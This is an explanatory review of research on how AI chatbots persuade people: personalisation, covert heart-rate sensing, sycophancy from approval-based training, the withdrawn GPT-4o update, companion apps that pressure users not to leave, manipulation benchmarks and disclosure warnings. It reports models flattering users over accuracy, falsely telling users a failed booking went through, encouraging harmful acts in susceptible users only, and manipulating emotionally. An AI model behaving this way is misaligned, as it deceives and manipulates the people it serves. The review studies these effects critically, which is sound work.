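The most often cited evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 Americans held short online debates on subjects such as school uniforms, each arguing a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

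People who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human without them. That figure is easy to misread. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive. But the 81.2 percent combines the effect of the data with the effect of swapping a human for GPT-4. Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were already 21.9 percent higher than a human's, though that difference could easily be chance. Dividing one result by the other isolates the effect of the data:

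1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The personal facts therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 percent. This is a large effect, but it comes from two groups of 150 people, and the evidence for it is modest (*P* = 0.04). If the facts made no difference, a gap at least this big would occur about 4 percent of the time. Human debaters showed no detectable benefit from the same facts, perhaps because they had to read and use them under a time limit.

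GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with or without the profile. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues with different people, such as the cost of uniforms with one and discipline with another, but they did not establish this.

Argyle and colleagues tested tailoring directly with 3,681 Americans in two experiments, one on immigration and the other on political topics in schools. GPT-4 wrote some participants either a general message or one based on their demographic details and politics. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the chatbot either argued its case or conducted a motivational interview, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing their minds.

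Almost every approach shifted attitudes, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message was not clearly better than the general one, and neither was the arguing chatbot, even though it also had the participant's profile. The motivational interview, which relied on the participant's own experiences and supplied no new arguments, was often the weakest and had no detectable effect on attitudes about immigration.

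The researchers also had a model summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, and the summaries of the general and tailored messages overlapped heavily. This overlap suited their aim of varying the customisation but not the quality of the argument. It may also help explain the result, because tailoring has little room to improve a message if the main argument stays the same. If Salvi's team are right that GPT-4 chose different issues for different people, tailoring could change more of the argument in their debates.

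Argyle's experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could not rule out a gain of half a point. A much larger study later found a gain of about that size.

### A gain of 0.43 points

The UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalisation. The simplest gave the chatbot the participant's initial rating of the policy and their written explanation for that rating. The second trained the chatbot on past conversations, about half of which came with the participant's attitude, explanation and nine further details, including age, party and trust in AI. The third gave all this information to the reward model that chose between the chatbot's draft replies. For example, if a voter had written that she distrusted developers, the reward model could favour a draft about tenants' savings over one about new building.

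Averaged over all three, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. The average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points, so the relative gain was

0.43 / 9.4 ≈ 0.046

or just under 5 percent. Put another way, 1,000 personalised conversations would move opinions by about as much in total as 1,046 ordinary ones. The prompt to present facts and evidence added about five times as much.

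The ordinary chatbots in the study could also respond to what people wrote, and people already revealed a good deal about themselves in these conversations. The 0.43 points measure the effect of adding more information, so they don't show how much responding to the individual matters overall.

The estimate may also be out of date. Chen and colleagues point out that the study tested no models newer than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, and later ones may make better use of a profile. A campaign that already holds the data might well personalize its messages for even a 5 percent gain, since adding a few lines to a prompt costs almost nothing, but buying data for the purpose would be harder to justify.

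### Memory of earlier conversations

A chatbot with memory can build its own profile of a voter. The software usually summarises past conversations and adds the summary to the system prompt. A voter who mentioned her daughter's asthma on Monday may then get an argument about damp housing on Thursday.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues compared this kind of memory with a ready-made profile. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received a running summary of the earlier sessions. Another group's chatbot received a description of each participant that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long intake survey. In these descriptions, a rating of 4 out of 5 became a phrase such as "often stays on task". The control group's chatbot started afresh each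 day.

Participants noticed the personalisation, but it had little other effect. Over the week, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful, at much the same rate, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

At the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's instructions to personalise its replies may have caused the difference. People may find a chatbot presumptuous if it acts familiar too soon. Memory can't explain the difference, because on the first day the chatbot had nothing to remember.

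Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal disclosures rose daily in every group, and about 60 percent faster in the memory group than in the control group, though the memory group did not report a greater increase in intimacy than the others. This could matter to a campaign, since each disclosure gives the chatbot more to use next time. But the study concerned relationship advice, not political persuasion. The chatbots also had instructions to use only what people had stated and not to infer other traits, so the experiment did not test the effect of combining memory with inference.

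### Heart rate and pupil size

A watch, earbud or headset can give a chatbot information that the user never chose to share. In *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues secretly passed 24 people's heart rate and pupil data to GPT-4 Turbo while it argued against their opinions on subjects such as education and the cost of living. The participants wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors, so the equipment looked the same whether or not the chatbot received the data.

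At each turn, the model received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with the person's resting averages. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In a preliminary test, four researchers checked replies for signs of adapting to emotion. They found such signs in 99.6 percent of judgements when the model had both the data and the instruction to use it, 15 percent when it had only the instruction and 3 percent when it had only the data.

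The signals changed the replies, but the study did not test whether the model identified people's emotions correctly. A racing heart could come from anger, excitement or the effort of arguing aloud under a time limit.

Each participant had four conversations, two in which the chatbot had the data and two in which it did not. In the first two conversations, before anyone told them about the sensing, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when it had the data (95 percent interval 0.06 to 1.07). Their opinions moved towards its side in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

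After the researchers revealed the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Wei and colleagues don't claim that disclosure caused the drop. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness, practice or boredom with the chatbot could also have lowered the later ratings. They also found no clear sign that disclosure reduced the movement in opinions.

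Even the effect of the hidden sensing has more than one possible explanation. When the chatbot had heart and pupil data, 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent when it didn't. People may have found it more persuasive with the data because it made more statements, whether or not those statements suited their mood. The chatbots without data also weren't instructed to infer a person's state and choose a tone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the instruction. A further experiment could give some chatbots the same instruction but another person's readings, much as Hackenburg and Margetts tailored some messages to the wrong traits. If those chatbots were just as persuasive, the person's own heart and pupil data would not explain the effect.

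## How training for approval can produce flattery and emotional pressure

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told the chatbot what to argue. A chatbot can also flatter people or play on their feelings without such instructions, because its training rewarded replies that people liked.

### From ratings to flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that will probably encourage a user who asks whether films are getting longer, and also one who asks whether they are getting shorter.

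One source of flattery is reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines signals such as whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users. If users like agreement even when they are wrong, agreeing with them raises the score.

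Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that her city passed a rent cap last year, so her $300 increase must be illegal. In fact the council voted the cap down. One possible reply gently corrects her, and another tells her she is right to be furious. An imperfect fact-checker gives the accurate reply 0.8 and the false one 0.5. Among users in her position, 40 percent would give the correction a thumbs-up and 90 percent would give one to the agreeable reply. If *w* is the weight on approval, then

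reward = (1 − *w*) × accuracy score + *w* × approval

| Weight on approval | Accurate reply | Agreeable false reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When the weight on approval exceeds 0.375, training favours the false reply, even though nobody decided to mislead tenants. A perfect fact-checker, which would score the true reply 1 and the false one 0, would raise that threshold to about 0.67. But if a tenant asks whether rent caps are fair, there may be no correct answer to check the reply against, and approval then has much more influence on which reply training favours.

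*Framing the Narrative* (2026) summarizes earlier research that supports parts of this account. That research found that training on human feedback can make models more likely to give the answer a user prefers. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also more sycophantic on subjective questions, including political questions where the prompt identified the user as liberal or conservative.

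### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI said the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

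OpenAI's explanation resembles the tenant example. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

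The update had done well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because users like being flattered.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's guidelines for model behaviour had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will test models for sycophancy before launch and treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

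### Finding the users who reward bad advice

An earlier simulation produced more extreme behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models, which played the users. Before this, the model had already gone through safety training and behaved well in most of the settings.

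In one setting, users asked about politics. The model guessed their opinions from the wording of their questions and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion. It was already fairly sycophantic before this training. In another setting, the model was supposed to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

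The most worrying result came from a setting that resembled therapy. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when these few made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. Telling the two groups apart earned the highest reward, because the model would have lost the approval of the other 98 percent if it had encouraged everyone.

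Filtering out training conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did little to detect the problem. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model's test scores were about the same as the original's.

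No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to single out susceptible people, if such people exist and their writing reveals their susceptibility. It doesn't show that any company's chatbot does so. The researchers also note that models may have learned some of their sycophancy from text they were trained on before receiving any feedback, since people flatter each other in writing.

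### Warmer models make more mistakes

A model can become more sycophantic without being trained on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

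On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

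The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on the knowledge test, so they had mostly not forgotten the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned from human writing that people who want to be kind often avoid contradicting each other. This fits Anthropic's experiment on Claude, where strengthening the "loving" vector made replies warmer and less honest.

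To check whether retraining itself had reduced accuracy, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and inconsistent. This is somewhat reassuring about campaigns, which are more likely to write a prompt than to retrain a model. Still, a distressed tenant who is mistaken about the law is close to the worst case in these tests.

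### What flattery does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The Reddit community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

In one experiment, 800 Americans described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. After eight rounds of messages, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A developer who trains on those ratings would therefore reinforce the flattery.

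The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they had trouble writing neutral replies because people often took them as support.

Another experiment varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. A warm, human-sounding reply had no more effect on people's judgement than a neutral, machine-like one. The effect came from telling people they were right. This matches the experiments on listening, in which a sympathetic manner improved people's opinion of the speaker but did not make the speaker more persuasive.

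Sycophantic advice doesn't always strengthen people's first instincts. Human Progress quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 situations drawn from economics and the social sciences. On average, AI advice moved them away from their initial leanings, although the model flattered them and gave more reasons for their view than against it. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. One possible explanation is that people already knew the reasons for their own view, so even a few reasons against it were new to them. The chatbots in Cheng's experiments had a fixed verdict on the user's behaviour, which left less room for opposing reasons to sway people.

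### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say goodbye.

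In five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of the replies used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used it, so companion chatbots evidently can work without emotional pressure.

The researchers then tried five of the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. A reply could use more than one tactic, so the shares in the table overlap.

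| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages people sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 |
| Complains that it is too soon to leave | 34% | 0.98 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 |
| Ordinary goodbye (comparison) | – | 0.23 |

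All five tactics kept people talking. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led people to send extra messages after all five tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Among the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75 percent of users said again that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite. When a chatbot said it feared being alone, one user replied that it had been "more than enough". A company that measures engagement by counting messages would count these replies too.

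The app results are evidence of emotional pressure in real products, but they don't show what caused it. De Freitas and colleagues suspect commercial incentives. A company could have written the tactic into a prompt, or training that rewards long conversations could have produced it. On the apps with many characters, a clingy reply may also suit the character. None of the conversations were about politics. A campaign chatbot that pleaded with voters to stay might get more time to argue, but in another experiment the same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to want to stop using the app.

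### How often models manipulate, and whether it works

Developers have begun to test for manipulation before releasing models. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure a model's propensity to manipulate and its efficacy. Propensity is the share of its replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appealing to fear or guilt or inventing a deadline. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments or health supplements.

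One version of the chatbot had instructions to manipulate. Another had only a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of the first version's replies and 8.8 percent of the second's. Some manipulation therefore occurred without instructions to manipulate, though the prompt did ask the model to persuade.

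In the policy conversations, both versions changed more people's views than written information did. There was no detectable difference between their effects, even though one gave more than three times as many manipulative replies. In the investment and health conversations, the instruction to manipulate did increase some kinds of belief change, so the policy result may not hold for other topics.

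People were less likely to be persuaded by the chatbot when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

Other tests measure only a model's propensity to manipulate. In *CogManip* (2026), an AI judge scored 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored highest. All four also rank near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes for the answer they prefer. GPT-5.4 is an exception, with a high Arena ranking and a lower manipulation score. *CogManip* concludes that more capable models may carry more risk. The pattern could also mean that more manipulative models tend to be better liked, but 13 models are too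 few to tell.

A single manipulation score may not predict how a model behaves in other tasks. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six kinds of task, from negotiation to office work. When they ranked the models by manipulation rate in each task, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, close to zero. A model that rarely manipulates when negotiating a price could still mislead voters, so a developer would have to test it on political conversations.

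### Echoing a voter's politics

A sycophantic chatbot can influence politics without favouring a side. Suppose that supporters of a rent cap average 70 on a 100-point scale and an equal number of opponents average 30. A chatbot that tells everyone they are right might move supporters to 73 and opponents to 27. The overall average is still 50 and nobody has switched sides, but the gap has grown from 40 points to 46. An experiment that measured only average support would show no effect.

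To flatter a user's political views, a chatbot needs some information about what they are. Users often state their views, and when they don't, the model can try to infer them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models inferred people's political views from their earlier interactions, and people tended to rate the inferences as somewhat or very accurate. Access to past interactions may therefore make political flattery easier.

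Researchers can detect this kind of echo by changing only who the user is. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does this for international conflicts. A model analyses the same conflict for a user from the attacking country and for one from the country under attack, and a judge who doesn't know which is which decides whether either analysis is more favourable to the attacker. The same method would work for a landlord and a tenant who ask about the same rent cap. The answers could reasonably differ in emphasis, since the two users face different consequences, but the chatbot's estimate of how the cap would affect construction shouldn't depend on who is asking.

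Direct evidence that political flattery changes people's opinions is limited. The main source, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost, the first used GPT-4o to discuss gun control, and the second used GPT-5 to discuss abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

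The result held across several topics and models, which makes a chance result less likely. But the researchers set up the chatbots to be sycophantic. An ordinary assistant may flatter less or mention the other side more often, as in the experiment where advice moved people away from their first leanings. Nobody has yet followed voters over months of ordinary use to see whether their assistants harden their views.

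## What changes when people know they are talking to an AI

A common proposal for limiting a chatbot's influence is to tell people what they are dealing with. In the rent case, the mayoral campaign could tell the voter that she is texting with an AI, that the AI is meant to win her vote, or that it is using information about her. An AI label tends to make a sympathetic reply seem less caring, but it usually leaves an argument about as persuasive as before. A warning that the chatbot is meant to change her mind can reduce its persuasive effect by around half. Researchers have studied notices about personal data much less.

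### The same sympathy under a different name

The label effect is the change in how people judge a message when they are told that an AI wrote it. Researchers measure it by keeping the message the same and changing only the supposed author. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, did this in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and were told that either an AI or another participant was writing back. After 60 seconds, everyone received a reply from a language model. Across the studies, people rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, when they thought a person had written it.

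In the first study, people rated replies labeled as human 0.34 standard deviations more empathetic than replies labeled as AI. Zhao (2025) repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model for a Stanford course, and found a gap of 0.47 standard deviations (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). The average empathy rating was 9.2 out of 10 under the human label and 8.5 under the AI label, so people still rated the reply highly when they believed an AI wrote it.

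An AI label reduces the value of some kinds of empathy more than others. Rubin's team also had the model write replies that emphasised one component of empathy at a time. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that replies showing understanding scored almost the same under either label, but those expressing shared feeling or concern scored lower when people thought an AI had written them. In the rent case, an AI label would probably weaken "I'm heartbroken for you" but not "You have to find another $300 a month."

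Suspicion alone can have a similar effect. Among people whose reply was labelled as human-written, those who suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped write it found it less empathic. Zhao's smaller study found no reliable sign of this pattern. If the pattern is real, campaign volunteers who write their own messages may get less credit for them as AI writing becomes more common.

The label effect was harder to detect in an experiment on relationship advice. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), people rated 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, half written by GPT-4 and half by people. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label made no statistically significant difference to any rating. But the threshold for significance was stricter than usual, and in all eight comparisons advice labelled as AI-written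 had a lower average rating than advice labelled as human-written, by 0.04 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale.

The researchers had also excluded nearly a third of the original participants for failing to recall their instructions, so in the second experiment they repeated the label on every page. The AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60, and ratings of shared feeling from 3.41 to 3.08. Ratings of understanding and concern did not drop significantly. The effect may have been fairly small because the participants were reading advice to somebody else, and so had less reason to mind whether the writer cared.

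### Choosing a person but preferring the AI's words

People who want comfort can often choose where to look for it. When Rubin's team offered a choice between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one, many participants waited for the human. Some would wait just to have a person read their story, even if they got no reply.

Wenger and colleagues let people choose repeatedly between a human and an AI, then showed them a real reply from the source they had picked. In three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as a father's sudden death, and in the fourth they described their own lives. Participants chose the human more often in every study but rated the AI's replies as more empathic. The table shows how many points higher they rated the AI's replies on a seven-point scale.

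| Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices that went to the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Student research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| Student research assistants (new participants) | 58% | 0.83 |
| Crisis responders and laypeople picked for writing well | 62% | 0.18 |
| Strangers online, replying about the participant's own life | 58% | 0.26 |

The AI's lead was much smaller against the better human writers. The preference for humans was far from universal, since about a quarter of participants in two of the studies chose the AI most of the time. All the human writers were strangers, and a friend's reply might do better than a stranger's or the AI's.

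These ratings are consistent with the label effect, because an AI label lowers the score of a given text but the AI's text usually starts with a higher score. A rough estimate of the AI's remaining lead is 0.2 standard deviations, which is its pooled lead of 0.54 in earlier research minus the label effect of 0.34. In the experiment on feeling heard that Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, correctly labelled AI and human replies scored about the same.

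The reason people choose the human is less clear. They may value the effort a person puts in, but Wenger's participants thought the AI's replies had taken more effort. The psychologist Desmond Ong offers another reason in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. He says empathy between people builds a relationship that either can turn to later. For example, a voter who talks to a campaign volunteer may see her again at a neighbourhood meeting.

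### Labels and persuasion

In most experiments, people don't discount an argument because it comes from an AI, even though they might discount an AI's sympathy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, using the information prompt from the large UK study. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chat had no label, and by 13.1 points when a prominent "AI-generated" label appeared before and during it. The results rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

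People learned almost nothing new from the label. In every group, 98 to 99 percent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30 percent of the group without a label remembered seeing one. A stricter test is to tell some people that the author is human. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports such a test with 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written policy messages credited to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly between the three groups.

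Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, got the same result in conversation. GPT-4o argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others were told it was an "expert". Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two groups. In the expert group, 21 percent suspected an AI, but excluding them didn't change the result.

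A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the AI label to help reduce belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19, partly because people may worry less about losing face in front of a machine. Instead, confidence in the theories fell by about 13 points among people who thought they were debating a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker, and by 7 among those who knew they were debating an AI. The second group also saw their partner as less neutral.

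Ballot and colleagues suggest that health is a more personal subject, or that people have become warier of chatbots since Boissin's experiment. The comparison may also be uneven because the team removed 87 people who doubted the claim that their partner was human. These people may have been unusually suspicious and resistant to any argument. They were similar to the others in age, education and starting beliefs, but could still have been more suspicious in general.

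An AI label should matter most to people who would otherwise assume they were talking to a person. A voter who opens ChatGPT already knows it is an AI, but one who gets a text from "Sam at the campaign" may picture a volunteer. Ballot's result suggests that learning Sam is an AI could make Sam's arguments less convincing to that voter.

The label may affect sympathy more than persuasion because, judging by the experiments on listening, sympathy adds little to persuasion. If voters are persuaded mostly by facts, they can discount the warm words and still be moved by the rest. But the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was instructed to avoid emotional appeals, so it offered little sympathy for the label to undermine. A chatbot that relied on claims of shared feeling might lose more of its persuasiveness when labeled.

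### Warnings about the chatbot's purpose

Another group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label and a warning that read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The warning also named the policy, quoted the chatbot's instructions and revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. Opinions in this group shifted by 6.3 points, half as much as without any notice, although everyone talked to the same chatbot.

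People who saw the warning argued back more in their heads than those who didn't, and found the conversation more manipulative. They weren't noticeably angrier, and they sent slightly more messages. They also rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

A vaguer warning can work as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In one, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, from gun sales to immigration. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of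 an issue.

Across both experiments, warnings reduced belief change by 48.1 percent (95 percent interval 36.8 to 59.5). The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, so the effect on opinion was small even though the relative reduction was large. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. This fuller warning reduced belief change by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warnings' effect also didn't vary detectably across topics, or between factual and emotional appeals.

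A general warning works when an AI label doesn't, probably because people know they are talking to a machine but take it for a neutral source of information, and the warning gives them a reason to doubt its neutrality. A phone company or a school could also provide a general warning without the campaign's cooperation and without knowing any particular chatbot's instructions.

The warning had no detectable effect on people's general trust in AI, which fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the protection is fairly specific to persuasion. But every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade, so they couldn't observe whether people who had been warned would also discount an honest, balanced answer. They leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future research.

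### Perceived political bias

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came closer to testing how a warning affects the persuasiveness of accurate information. Its 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold.

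Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A stronger version added true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a genuine photo of him. Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inauguration and saw a photo of the two men together. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi.

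Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, 28 percent less than with no warning. Among people who had agreed strongly with a misconception, the share who gave it up completely fell from 34 to 22 percent. With the stronger warning, people wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. Their trust in AI also fell slightly.

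Most of the correction survived. But a few selected facts were enough to make people resist information that most economists accept, and the same company could look biased to either party. A politician who dislikes what chatbots tell voters about an economic plan could use this tactic without lying.

### Notices about personal data

A notice about personalisation might read, "This chat uses information about you to tailor its replies." A voter would learn from this that the replies were tailored, but not which sentences were affected. Her profile is part of the model's input, so it can influence every word of a reply.

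Suppose a chatbot tells a voter how many homes a rent cap would cover, then mentions that damp flats are bad for children with asthma. She may notice that the asthma point is aimed at her, because she once told the chatbot about her daughter. She is much less likely to guess that the figures came first because her profile lists her as an accountant, or that the chatbot left out the candidate's parking charges because she drives. A notice that highlights tailored sentences would not reveal that omission.

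The campaign couldn't simply look up how the profile changed a reply either. It could generate the reply with and without the profile and compare the two, but a model words its replies differently each time. Separating the profile's effect from chance would take many replies of each kind, and the result would be a tendency, such as citing more statistics and saying less about landlords.

There is little direct evidence on the effects of telling people that a message uses their personal data. Pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-matched advertisements, and the experiment with hidden heart and pupil sensing could not isolate the effect of disclosure. Since extra personal data added less than half a point to persuasion in the UK study, a notice about it probably can't reduce persuasion by much. A notice could still help people object to a campaign's use of their data if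 it lists the data.

### Disclosure as a safeguard

A warning that weakens all persuasion equally can leave people worse informed than no warning would. Suppose 100 voters ask chatbots how many homes the rent cap would cover. Eighty get an accurate answer that moves their estimates 6 points closer to the truth, and 20 get a misleading one that moves them 6 points away. On average, estimates move 3.6 points closer to the truth. A warning that halves the effect of every answer reduces that gain to 1.8 points, while one that halves only the effect of the misleading answers raises it to 4.2. If most of the answers were misleading, even a warning that weakened them all equally would help.

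A more selective approach is to show the warning only when a chatbot is campaigning. But this relies on campaigns to disclose that their chatbots are campaigning, and they have good reasons not to, since disclosure makes the chatbots less persuasive and the campaigns' methods look worse. Only honest campaigns would accept these disadvantages, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

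The experiments also tested each warning just before a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to the warning. A voter who sees the same sentence above every chat may stop reading it, as many people do with cookie notices, or may begin to routinely ask who is behind a chatbot. Finding out would require an experiment that repeats the warning over weeks.

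In one respect, these experiments may understate the effect of a warning. Participants had to stay for at least two or three exchanges, but a voter who learns that a campaign's chatbot is meant to change her mind can close the chat before reading its arguments.

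## How much AI persuasion reaches voters outside experiments

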